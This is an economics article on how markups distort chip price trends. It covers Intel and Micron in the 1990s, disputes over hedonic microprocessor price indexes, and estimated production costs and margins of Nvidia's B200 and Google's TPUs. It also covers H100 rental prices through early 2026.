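Microprocessor prices fell 33 percentage points a year faster after 1994 than before. The change in the markup accounted for 8 of these points. The economists attribute most of the other 25 to real improvements in chip design, such as built-in cache memory, and to buyers' willingness to pay more for speed as the internet spread. After 2001, the decline slowed by 23 points a year, with the markup contributing 16.5 points and the cost per transistor 9. But ending the second period in 2000 instead of 2001 reduces the markup's contribution to 5 points and makes cost the main factor.

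Markups matter more for memory chips, where they account for 29 of the 39 points by which the price decline sped up in 1995 and 26 of the 43 points by which it slowed in 2001. Memory chips from different manufacturers are close substitutes, so their prices depend on the whole industry's factory capacity. Manufacturers added a lot of capacity in the mid-1990s, and prices dropped quickly from late 1995 to mid-1998. Prices then held almost steady until late 2000, as the industry consolidated and demand for computers boomed. Intel had few competitors and could keep its margin much steadier.

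The effect on a forecast is easiest to see when the memory figures are turned into growth rates.

| Growth per year, Micron | 1990–95 | 1995–2001 | 2001–04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar of price | 16% | 113% | 20% |
| Transistors per dollar of cost | 33% | 82% | 33% |

Prices understated the rate of progress by half in the early 1990s and overstated it in the late 1990s. A forecaster extrapolating from prices in 2001 would have expected transistors per dollar to keep more than doubling each year, but growth soon fell to 20% a year. Cost data would have reduced this error but not eliminated it, because costs also began to fall more slowly.

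Over the full period, the swings in the markup nearly cancel out. Compounded from the annual averages, Micron's markup was about 3% higher in 2004 than in 1990, and Intel's was about 11% higher than in 1988. The resulting error in the growth rate is less than 1% a year for both companies, compared with about 17% a year for Micron between 1995 and 2001. This fits the argument that, because margins are bounded, price trends are a reliable guide to costs over long periods but can be misleading over short ones.

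The price indexes cover many manufacturers, but the costs and markups come from one company in each market, Intel for microprocessors and Micron for memory. Intel's operating cost covers the whole company, but the economists divide it only by the transistors in its microprocessors. The memory figures for 2001 to 2004 give some idea of the size of such errors. A memory chip's main quality is its storage capacity, which is proportional to its number of transistors, so the last column should be close to zero. It is 5.5 points, half as large as the markup's contribution in those years.

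### Accounting cost and the pace of technology

For both kinds of chip, the cost per transistor fell more slowly after 2001. The economists checked whether slower engineering explained this by measuring the technology cycle, the time the industry needs to shrink the smallest feature on a chip by 30%, which halves the area of a circuit. The cycle averaged three years from 1969 to 1993 and about two years from then until 2005, with no sign of lengthening after 2001. Intel also gave them its cost per transistor for advanced, high-volume chips, excluding research and development. This cost fell by about 35% a year throughout the period from 1995 to 2005.

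So the speed-up of the mid-1990s had a technological cause, although it was smaller than prices suggested. The slowdown of 2001 did not come from slower miniaturisation. The economists suspect that Intel's average cost fell more slowly because the mix of chips it sold changed, as did the volume over which it spread its fixed costs.

The second reason reflects a general weakness of company accounts. They show average cost, which is total cost divided by output, instead of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research and overheads and $10 on making each chip. If it sells 100 million chips, the average cost is $30. If it sells 200 million with the same technology, the average cost is $20. At a constant price of $40, the markup over average cost rises from 1.3 to 2, while the markup over marginal cost stays at 4. In the accounts, a boom in sales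 can therefore look like a technical advance combined with a widening margin.

Whether markups appear to rise or fall can depend on which costs are counted. Intel's gross margin on microprocessors shrank considerably between 1993 and 1999. But Aizcorbe mentions an earlier comparison that included design and research in costs, in which Intel's company-wide markup rose slightly between the first and second halves of the 1990s. Both can be true because, if research and overheads grow more slowly than sales, the company can accept a thinner margin on each chip and still keep the same share of its revenue as profit.

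If the economists had used Intel's own production costs instead of the broader measure of cost from its accounts, cost would have explained little of why microprocessor prices fell more slowly after 2001, and the markup would have had to explain more. Their finding that markups distort price trends holds with either measure, but the size of the distortion depends on which one is used.

### When Intel stopped cutting its posted prices

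All of these calculations require a reliable price, and Intel's published prices became much less informative from the mid-2000s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, collected Intel's price lists for desktop microprocessors. Intel cut the posted price of every model it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did so for about 60% of models introduced between 2004 and 2009 and about 20% of later ones.

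When chip prices follow this pattern, a matched-model index misses the fall in the price of performance. If chip A stays at $800 when chip B comes out at $800 with twice the performance, the index stays flat because neither chip's price has changed. The official US producer price index for microprocessors, which uses this method, fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6% a year from 2009 to 2013.

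Outsiders can't tell whether customers really paid the posted prices. Intel may have kept older models expensive and sold few of them, or it may have given large customers growing discounts that didn't appear on its lists. Byrne and colleagues looked for a method that would work in either case. They used a hedonic regression, which estimates how price depends on quality across different products. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted

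ln(price) = a + b ln(performance) + d D,

where D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient b shows how much more buyers pay for a faster chip, and d measures how the price of a chip with given performance changed from one year to the next. Performance comes from SPEC, a standard set of tests that time a processor on tasks such as word processing and speech recognition. In their preferred version, they used only prices from each model's first four quarters, before hidden discounts or falling sales could distort the result much.

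| Average price change per year | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official producer price index | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, SPEC performance, first-year prices | −42% | −46% | −42% |
| Hedonic, SPEC performance, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, first-year prices | −41% | −18% | −14% |

By the preferred measure, prices fell about as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning. A regression that replaces the test scores with technical characteristics such as clock speed, cache memory and the number of processor cores shows a marked slowdown (last row).

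Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, considers that slowdown real. His hedonic index, which also controls for technical characteristics, shows much slower declines in both list and retail prices over the previous decade. He argues that characteristics such as cache and the number of cores affect a chip's manufacturing cost as well as its performance, so they belong in the regression even if test scores capture performance perfectly. He thinks the steady fast decline most likely results from leaving them out.

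Byrne and colleagues reply that a regression on technical characteristics implies no improvement in microprocessor quality from 2010 to 2013, which contradicts the industry's standard tests. They suspect that the regression relies too heavily on clock speed, which stopped rising after 2004 because faster chips overheated. The two sides also disagree about whether hidden discounts made Intel's list prices less accurate. Flamm doubts that they did, because he found no change after 2006 in the relationship between list prices and those of an online retailer. Byrne and his co-authors answer that small buyers pay retail prices, which are not evidence of what large computer manufacturers pay.

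Other chips could in principle help to settle the question. If miniaturisation had become much more expensive, memory prices should also have fallen more slowly. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2015), in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, an earlier version of the same study, saw no clear trend towards slower declines in memory prices, but Flamm reads the memory data as further evidence of a slowdown.

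Growth in performance per dollar can be estimated more simply, without choosing a regression. Byrne and colleagues report that the average posted price of newly introduced chips fell by 11% a year from 2000 to 2013. They estimate that performance grew by 29% a year after 2004, using a test that takes fuller account of multiple cores. Flamm finds growth of 17% to 25% on tests that run one program at a time. These figures imply that performance per dollar at launch grew by roughly 30% to 45% a year. The official index therefore greatly understated the improvement, whichever side is right about the regression.

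The calculation also gives a slower rate than the preferred hedonic index, whose price decline of 42% a year corresponds to 72% annual growth in quality per dollar. The difference comes mostly from the coefficient b, which was between 2 and 3 after 2006. At such values, a chip with twice the performance sells for four to seven times as much, so the regression counts it as four to seven times the quality. This is a sensible way to measure what chips are worth to their buyers. But AI forecasters who want to know how many operations a budget will buy need performance per dollar, and the hedonic index would overstate its growth.

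### Performance and manufacturing cost after 2000

In *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, Pillai measures progress by performance alone rather than by price, so that changes in competition or demand can't be mistaken for changes in technology. He finds that microprocessor performance grew 28% a year from 1971 to 1989, 50% from 1990 to 2000, and 23% from 2001 to 2008.

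In his model, performance depends on how quickly equipment makers enable smaller transistors and on how well chip designers use the extra transistors. He attributes the acceleration of the 1990s to the equipment makers and the later slowdown to chip design. When clock speeds stopped rising, designers put several processor cores on each chip. Many programs can't divide their work among cores, so the extra transistors improved performance less than before.

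The finding that technology did not slow down after 2001 holds for miniaturisation and for Intel's production cost per transistor, but users were getting less extra performance from each new generation. Part of the slower price decline could therefore reflect a real slowdown, in addition to Intel's rising markup. Pillai's approach can't show how large that part was, because it measures performance and not cost.

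Flamm examines manufacturing cost separately with another identity:

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of silicon × area per transistor.

For decades, the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slightly, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers. If that cost is constant, the cost per transistor falls by 21% a year when the area per transistor halves every three years, and by almost 30% a year when it halves every two. Buyers receive the whole saving only in some circumstances, such as when competition is perfect and unit costs don't depend on volume. Where a few companies dominate, prices can fall by more or less than costs.

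Flamm uses figures that Intel presented in 2015 to separate changes in processing cost per unit area from changes in area per transistor between 2002 and 2014. The processing cost per unit area rose 2.5-fold, partly because the industry never made an expected move to larger wafers, while the area per transistor shrank by 96%. Together, these changes reduced the cost per transistor by 89%, or about 17% a year.

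That is half the rate of 35% a year that Intel's earlier data show for 1995 to 2005, and the two series disagree even for the years they both cover, possibly because they include different chips and different parts of the manufacturing cost. Flamm also doubts the newer figures because the area per transistor shrinks by the same percentage through five successive generations. This suggests that Intel extrapolated a trend instead of averaging its actual production, so even a manufacturer's own cost data can be unreliable.

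From about 2012, several companies that design chips but pay others to manufacture them complained that the cost per transistor had stopped falling. Charts from those years often show it rising. Flamm thinks these charts probably include the customer's fixed costs for design and for the masks that print the circuits, which manufacturers leave out of their own figures. He cites an estimate that the cost of designing an advanced chip rose from less than $30 million in 2004 to $270 million in 2014. A company that sells a chip in huge numbers can spread these fixed costs over many units, but for a company with small sales, the newest process may cost more per transistor than the old one. Nvidia and AMD, which both design graphics chips, skipped a generation of manufacturing technology and waited from 2011 to 2016 to move to the following one.

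## Production costs and margins of today's AI chips

Nvidia publishes its gross margin every quarter but doesn't disclose what any particular chip costs to make. To compare price-performance with cost-performance for AI chips, an analyst has to combine Nvidia's accounts with outside estimates of production cost. Epoch AI has published detailed production cost estimates. It also maintains two price-performance trends, which grow at quite different rates.

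### Two price trends

The older trend orders chips by release date. Epoch AI calculates a price for each leading datacenter GPU by dividing the inflation-adjusted launch price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. Each model counts once, regardless of how many units Nvidia sold. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, estimated that performance per dollar grew about 30% a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a similar rate, doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and describes Nvidia's Blackwell generation as continuing the pattern.

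The newer trend weights chips by what buyers spend on them. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI calculates

performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold / total price of all chips sold

for 24 chips from six designers. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Most chips keep a single price throughout the series, so the average changes mainly when buyers switch to different chips. At the end of 2025, the GB200, the form in which Nvidia sells most of its B200 chips, offered about 1.8 times the performance per dollar of the older H100. The GB300, an upgrade with more memory, offered 2.3 times as much as the H100. These two Blackwell products accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later.

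Once most buyers had switched to the new generation of chips, performance per dollar nearly stopped growing, rising by only 2.5% between the last two quarters of 2025 in Epoch AI's table. A forecaster who extrapolated from the period after mid-2024 would be assuming that the growth from a single change of generation will continue indefinitely. The three-year average is safer, but it still covers only one complete change of generation and the end of an earlier one.

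### Testing the effect of in-house chips

The spending-weighted series counts Google's and Amazon's in-house chips without a margin like Nvidia's, so a shift towards those chips could have produced some of the growth.

Readers can check this by using the published table to average performance per dollar across any group of chips, weighting each chip by the spending on it. The table below compares the average for all 24 chips with the average for Nvidia's four main product lines, which are all counted at sale prices.

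| Performance per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) | First quarter of 2023 | Last quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 0.92 | 2.32 | 2.5-fold |
| Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 | 0.75 | 2.13 | 2.8-fold |

Nvidia's chips improved slightly more than the average. A regression through all twelve quarters also shows this, with growth of 49% a year for all chips, which matches Epoch AI's result, and about 50% for the four Nvidia lines. Adding the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, lowers the Nvidia figure to 48%. In-house chips therefore raise the level of the series, by about 9% in late 2025, but don't explain its growth.

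The flat period in average performance per dollar was partly due to a change in the mix of sellers. Google's TPUs made up a larger part of the market in early 2023 than they did a year later, when purchases of Nvidia's H100 had soared. This shift towards chips with Nvidia's margin held the average down, as did sales of the H20. Among the four Nvidia lines, performance per dollar grew by about 15% a year up to mid-2024.

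In-house chips could also distort the trend in future. If buyers moved a tenth of their spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPU v6e, average performance per dollar would rise by about 16% at late-2025 values. Google and its partner Broadcom have also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, which could lower the average because the prices will include a profit for Google. Epoch AI's series doesn't yet cover these sales.

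The test can't show whether Nvidia's own margin changed, because it uses sale prices for all four lines. A price cut raises performance per dollar in the trend even when the chip stays the same. For example, Epoch AI assumes that the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Together with general inflation, this raised the chip's performance per dollar by 25%.

The choice of performance measure affects the result more than the in-house chips do. In a January 2026 table of chip sales, Epoch AI rated the B200 and B300 (the GPUs in the GB200 and GB300) as equal, each worth about 2.5 H100s. The price-performance series implies about 3.8 H100s for the GB300, most likely because the GB300 is faster than the GB200 only in 4-bit arithmetic. If the GB300 counted as 2.5 H100s here too, performance per dollar for the four Nvidia lines would have grown about 2.1-fold instead of 2.8-fold,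 or 32% a year instead of 46%. The lower rate is close to the older trend.

### What a B200 costs to make

Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to produce. It gives figures for the first four of the five parts of that cost, and the last is the rest of the total.

| Component | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Losses in packaging | $1,000 | 16% |
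| Processor silicon | $900 | 14% |
| Circuit board, power parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |

The silicon that does the calculations is one of the cheaper items in the cost of making an AI chip. A B200 contains two large pieces, each about 800 square millimetres, which TSMC cuts from wafers that cost around $17,000 each. Many of these pieces have defects. Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% of them work, most likely 60%.

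The memory cost is simple to calculate because the chip has 192 gigabytes at $14 to $17 per gigabyte. Packaging is harder to estimate because TSMC doesn't publish its price. Epoch AI starts with TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging and estimates the share that comes from CoWoS, the technique that joins processors to memory. It then estimates how much of this Nvidia pays and divides by the number of Blackwell chips. It also allows for Nvidia's packages being larger and more complex than average, which could make Nvidia's share of revenue up to 1.3 times its share of capacity.

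Nvidia also risks losing the most expensive parts during packaging, because nobody can recover the silicon or memory from a finished package that fails its test. Epoch AI assumes that 65% to 95% of packages pass. If 80% pass, Nvidia has to buy silicon and memory for 1.25 chips to get one working chip, which adds about $950 to the $3,800 cost of these parts. The estimates for this added cost alone range from $420 to $1,700.

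Epoch AI combines these uncertainties with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range and adds up the cost of one chip. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is. Epoch AI gives a range of $5,700 to $7,300 per chip.

The reported price of $30,000 to $40,000 is uncertain by a similar proportion. At a cost of $6,400, it implies a gross margin of 79% to 84%. The highest cost and lowest price give a markup of 4.1, while the lowest cost and highest price give 7.0. Any cost estimated from a price by assuming a margin of "about 80%" carries this uncertainty.

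Nvidia's accounts provide one independent check on the method. After the United States restricted exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down its stock of these chips by $1.9 billion. Accounting rules require companies to value stock at what it cost to make, so dividing the write-down by the estimated cost of an H20 should give the number of chips. Epoch AI gets 600,000 to 700,000, in line with outside reports of how many H20s the restrictions left unsold. This supports the cost model for Hopper, the previous generation of chips, which includes the H20. The check doesn't cover the newer, less reliable packaging process used for the B200.

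### Price-performance and cost-performance from Hopper to Blackwell

Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to produce. The H200 is an H100 with more memory, and Epoch AI groups the two as one product line in its sales data. The H200 and B200 estimates allow a rough comparison of two chip generations by price and by production cost.

| | H200 | B200, as sold in a GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
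| Performance (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Price in 2025 | $26,000 | $37,000 | 1.4 |
| Production cost | $3,480 | $6,400 | 1.8 |
| Markup | 7.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |

Performance per dollar of purchase price rose by 78%, but performance per dollar of production cost rose by only 37%. The difference comes from Nvidia's markup, which fell by about 23%. On a logarithmic scale, the thinner markup accounts for a little under half of buyers' gain. Intel's falling markups in the 1990s also made progress look faster than it was, but they explained at most a quarter of the price decline.

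The size of the effect is very uncertain. Epoch AI's price range for 2025 is $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200 together, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200. The H200 markup could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 to 8.6 and the B200 markup from 4.5 to 7.4, so the markup may not have changed. The prices also include some server parts that the production cost estimates leave out.

Other evidence is consistent with this. In *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200*, a SemiAnalysis article from the week of Blackwell's announcement, Patel, Xie and Tseng (2024) put the H100's gross margin above 85% and said Nvidia was asking less for the new chips than many people expected. They explained that Blackwell's costs rose so much because Nvidia had, for the first time, kept its datacenter GPUs on the same manufacturing process as the previous generation, so it had to double the amount of silicon instead of fitting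 more transistors into the same area.

Industry totals provide a second, cruder check. From 2024 to 2025, the total performance of the chips in Epoch AI's sales table grew about 3.1-fold, while the four largest American chip designers' spending on components grew 2.4-fold, from $22 billion to $52 billion. Performance per dollar of components therefore grew by roughly a third, compared with 91% for performance per dollar of chip price. The actual gap is smaller because spending in 2025 included parts for chips that Nvidia hadn't yet sold, including about 700,000 H200s.

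Both comparisons count only calculations, but a large part of Blackwell's extra cost pays for memory. The B200 has 192 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200 and 80 for the H100. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% of spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Buyers whose work depends on moving data get more from a B200 than its calculation speed suggests, so their cost-performance improved by more than 37%.

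### Nvidia's company-wide margin

NVIDIA (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter that ended in October 2025, well below the 80% or more that the B200 estimate implies. Most Blackwell revenue comes from boards, trays and complete racks, which also contain ordinary processors, networking equipment and other parts. Nvidia probably earns a lower margin on these parts than on the GPU.

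For example, suppose that Nvidia sells a GPU that costs $6,400 to make for $35,000, along with $7,100 of other equipment at a 30% margin. The total price is $42,100 and the total cost is about $11,400, so the combined margin is 73%. A modest amount of low-margin equipment is therefore enough to reconcile the two figures. The company-wide margin also reflects non-AI products, such as graphics cards for gaming, and losses on unsold stock.

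Nvidia's company-wide margin has been fairly stable during the AI boom. Morningstar reports that it rose to 75% in the quarter to October 2023, on an adjusted basis that leaves out some expenses. Under Nvidia's standard accounting, it was 74.6% in the quarter to October 2024, 72.4% in the quarter to July 2025 and 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the markup fell from 3.9 to 3.8 times cost, a drop of less than 5%. The chip-level estimates also show a fall, but of a different size. The two can differ because the share of racks in Nvidia's sales changed and because other equipment makes up much of the company's costs.

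Over a longer period, Nvidia's markup rose from about 2.5 in the late 2010s, as implied by a gross margin of roughly 60%, to almost 3.8 in late 2025. The following table shows how much such a rise affects the trend, assuming it took nine years and price-performance grew by 30% a year.

| Gross margin at the start | Markup at the start | Growth in markup per year | Growth in cost-performance per year |
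|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 7.3% | 39% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 4.6% | 36% |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.3% | 32% |

With a starting margin of 60%, price trends would have understated progress in cost-performance by about 6 percentage points a year. This error is smaller than the gap between Epoch AI's two price trends. Between Hopper and Blackwell, price trends appear to have overstated progress instead.

However, the change in the company-wide margin may be a poor measure of the change in margins on AI chips. Nvidia's main business used to be graphics cards for gaming. Its datacenter revenue grew from $15 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later, and the datacenter business has supplied more than 80% of revenue since 2024. If a company always earned a 50% margin on gaming cards and 80% on datacenter chips, its overall margin would rise from 53% to 77% as datacenter chips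 went from 10% to 90% of its sales. Its overall markup would double even though the margin on each product stayed the same.

If Nvidia's datacenter chips already had high margins in 2016, the correction in the table is too large, and the price trend for those chips was closer to their cost trend. An estimate of what an older flagship such as the P100 cost to make would largely settle whether margins were already high. Nvidia launched the P100 in 2016 at $5,700. If it cost $1,000 to make, its markup was about the same as the B200's today, and if it cost $2,000, the markup has roughly doubled since then.

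### Profits along the supply chain

Epoch AI's estimates for Google's TPUs show what an accelerator costs a buyer that doesn't have to pay Nvidia. Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom does the detailed design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Epoch AI estimates the production cost of each TPU and adds Broadcom's gross margin, which it puts at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50% to 65%.

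| Chip | Production cost | Price to Google |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | $950–1,400 | about $2,700 |
| TPU v5p | $2,300–2,900 | about $6,000 |
| TPU v6e | $1,600–1,900 | about $4,100 |
| TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | about $12,000 |

The TPU values in the price-performance series are therefore more than twice the chips' production cost, while the B200's price is five to six times its production cost. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2. Amazon does more of the design itself and reportedly leaves its partners thinner margins than Google leaves Broadcom.

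Most of the apparent gap in performance per dollar between Nvidia's chips and Google's comes from margins. The TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB200 offers 1.8 times, so the v6e appears to offer more than three times as much as the GB200. If Nvidia sold a B200 at Broadcom's 60% margin, the price would be $16,000, the GB200's multiple would rise to about 4.1, and the v6e's advantage would shrink to a factor of 1.4.

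The TPU estimates depend on the margin one assumes for Broadcom. In early 2024, its chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall gross margin, then about 75%. In 2025, Broadcom said the margins were lower than that, and in early 2026 Tan rejected a suggestion that they had fallen to between 45% and 50%. If Broadcom's margin fell from 70% to 60%, the price of a TPU that cost the same to make would drop by a quarter. Outside estimates of what Google pays for a TPU v7 range from $8,000 to $13,000.

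Nvidia's production cost also includes other companies' profits. Of the $6,400 it costs to produce a B200, about $5,900 goes to TSMC and the memory makers, including spending on parts that Nvidia later scraps. TSMC's gross margin has been above 50% for several years. The memory makers' margins rise and fall with supply and demand, as Micron's did in the 1990s. Neither TSMC nor the memory makers report a separate margin on parts for AI chips.

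Suppose both earn a 50% margin on their sales to Nvidia. Their production cost is then $2,950 per chip. With the remaining $500 of parts, a B200 costs about $3,450 before anyone in the chain takes a profit, or about a tenth of a $35,000 price. The next table shows how the chip's price would change if margins fell.

| Suppliers' gross margin | Nvidia's gross margin | Nvidia's production cost | Price | Gain in price-performance |
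|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | $6,400 | $35,000 | – |
| 40% | 82% | $5,400 | $29,600 | 1.2-fold |
| 50% | 60% | $6,400 | $16,000 | 2.2-fold |
| 40% | 60% | $5,400 | $13,500 | 2.6-fold |

Nvidia's margin matters much more than its suppliers' because it is much higher. If it fell to Broadcom's level, price-performance would more than double, about as much as three years of progress at 30% a year. This gain would happen only once and would require a rival or a large customer strong enough to force Nvidia's prices down.

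Recent shortages have given suppliers more power to raise prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the main bottleneck moved from packaging in late 2024 to memory in 2025. By the second half of 2025, four American designers were buying nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make this memory. Processor silicon was easier to get because AI companies could outbid the phone and computer makers that use most of TSMC's advanced wafers.

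Epoch AI's component estimates would mostly miss any resulting rise in the suppliers' margins, because they use one price range for each generation of memory and a fixed price for each type of wafer. The estimated growth in spending on memory therefore comes from more chips with more memory in each, rather than from higher prices for the same memory. If memory makers charged more for the same product during 2025, Nvidia's production cost was higher than estimated and its chip-level margin was lower, with some of the profit going to the memory makers instead. The shortage grew worse in 2026, when rents for older chips also rose.

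### Whether research is part of the cost

One objection to this comparison is that production cost is the wrong benchmark, because Nvidia has to pay for research and software out of its gross margin. A high margin might then be the normal way to recover those costs, and we shouldn't expect competition to remove it.

The operating expenses in Nvidia's accounts include research and development as well as sales and administration, so they set an upper limit on current research spending and on how much of the margin that spending can explain.

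| | Quarter to October 2024 | Quarter to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $35.1 billion | $57.0 billion |
| Gross margin | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| Operating expenses as a share of revenue | 12% | 10% |
| Markup over production cost | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Markup over production cost and operating expenses | 2.66 | 2.72 |

In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia earned a gross profit of almost $42 billion and had operating expenses of less than $6 billion. Those expenses include research, which can therefore account for at most a seventh of gross profit. Operating profit was 63% of revenue. Even if operating expenses were doubled to allow for failed projects and a return on past investment, operating profit would still be more than half of revenue.

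Nvidia's past spending won't stop it from cutting prices if a strong competitor appears, because a company that has already developed a chip gains from selling it at any price above production cost. Today's profits may well be a reward for bets that Nvidia made many years ago, when few people expected AI to become a large market. Investors might not have funded those bets without the chance of a very large return, which would help explain why Nvidia earned the profit but doesn't determine how low the price could go.

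To keep developing new chips at the current pace, Nvidia has to cover its operating expenses as well as its production costs, which limits how far it can cut prices. In late 2025, the two added up to 37% of its revenue, so it could have cut prices by almost two thirds without making an operating loss if it had sold the same number of chips. If it had sold half as many and spent the same amount on research, it would have needed to charge 47% of its existing prices to break even. A fall in demand would therefore leave less room for price cuts than an increase in competition that left total sales unchanged.

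Including research costs also reverses the apparent trend in markups. Over the year to October 2025, Nvidia's markup over production cost fell by almost 5%, but its markup over all operating costs rose by about 2%. Revenue grew by 62% and operating expenses by 36%, so each dollar of sales paid for less research. Intel's accounts from the 1990s show the same pattern. Nvidia's price-performance grew slightly faster than its cost-performance over that year if cost includes only production, and slightly slower if it includes all operating costs.

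Sales have kept growing since the period covered by the table. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, 69% more than in the quarter to October 2025. Operating expenses would have had to rise by 69% in those nine months to stay at 10% of revenue. A forecaster who counts research as part of a chip's cost would see that part shrink during such a boom, regardless of any change in the technology.

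Nvidia's prices include its spending on research, whereas the figures for Google's and Amazon's in-house chips exclude the salaries of their chip designers. If Google spent $2 billion a year on designing TPUs and bought 2 million of them a year, design would add $1,000 to the cost of each chip. That is about a quarter of the price of a TPU v6e, and including it would reduce the chip's performance per dollar by a fifth. For a smaller company that spent the same amount on design but bought only 200,000 chips, design would add $10,000 to the cost of each, using up most of what the company saved by avoiding Nvidia's margin.

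## Rental prices of unchanged chips

Comparing prices across two generations of chips mixes the effects of better engineering with changes in Nvidia's markup. Tracking the rent of a chip already running in a datacenter avoids part of this problem. Its design is fixed and its owner has paid for it, so its production cost is the same whether it rents for $2 an hour or $4. Large changes in its rent therefore mostly reflect market conditions. The H100 suits this test well because many companies rent it out and records of its rent go back to 2023.

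The test has exceptions. Electricity can become more expensive, and higher interest rates raise the return an owner needs. New software can let an old chip do more useful work per hour, and the end of software support can make it almost worthless. Renters also pay less for an old chip once a better one is available, and owners who expect this soon have to earn their money back faster.

### What a rent has to cover

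A company that buys a GPU to rent it out needs an hourly rent of at least

r = P (d + i) / (8,760 u) + o.

P is the price of an installed GPU, including its share of the server and network. The GPU loses a share d of that price in a year, i is the yearly cost of capital, u is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that customers pay for, and o is the hourly cost of power and other running expenses. Suppose an installed GPU costs $40,000 and loses 20% of its value in a year, and capital costs 10% a year. The owner then needs $12,000 a year to cover depreciation and capital. If customers pay for 80% of the hours, that comes to about $1.71 per paid hour before running expenses.

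| Assumption changed | Required rent before power |
|---|---|
| None | $1.71 |
| Installed price of $50,000 | $2.14 |
| Cost of capital of 15% | $2.00 |
| Loss of value of 35% a year | $2.57 |
| Loss of value of 10% a year | $1.14 |
| Customers pay for 60% of the hours | $2.28 |

Electricity matters much less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts a 50-megawatt cluster at about 24,000 GB300 chips, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for each chip costs about $0.17 an hour, and an H100 uses less. If the price of electricity doubled, the owner of an H100 would have to charge less than $0.20 more per hour to cover the increase.

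The formula gives the rent that a buyer must expect before ordering a new chip. An installed chip can earn more or less than that. Like the solar manufacturers with too many factories, an owner with idle GPUs gains from any rent above running costs. In a shortage, rents can stay well above the required level until more chips arrive. Interest rates affect rents slowly, because they mainly change how many new chips companies buy.

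### The fall to 2025 and the rise of 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* accompanies a price history for the H100. The table shows the midpoints of its price ranges for one-year contracts and for on-demand use, which customers can start and stop at will. The index combines prices from many cloud companies with survey results.

| H100, dollars per hour | One-year contract | On-demand | Composite index |
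|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 3.05 | – | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.98 | – | 6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 2.35 | 3.90 | 4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.95 | 2.75 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.78 | 2.60 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | Sold out | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.40 | Sold out | – |

The one-year contract price fell by 44% from early 2023 to October 2025, or about 21% a year. This fall probably reflects competition from better chips as well as an easing shortage. If new chips offer 30% more performance per dollar each year, an old chip's rent has to fall by about 23% a year to stay competitive, which is close to the observed rate. The composite index fell faster, by about 34% a year from late 2023, so supply catching up with demand probably explains more of its decline. In *GPU Cloud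 Prices Collapse*, Crosley (2025), writing for a company that sells datacenter services, counted more than 300 new providers.

The increase since then is easier to interpret, because better chips can't make an old one more expensive. At the earlier pace, the contract price would have dropped by about 10% between October 2025 and March 2026. Instead it rose by 38%, to about 1.5 times the trend price. SemiAnalysis attributes the jump to demand from AI coding tools, image and video generation, and open-weight models. By its account, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September 2026. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had signed two or three years earlier, although a normal decline would have cut that rate by 40% or 50%.

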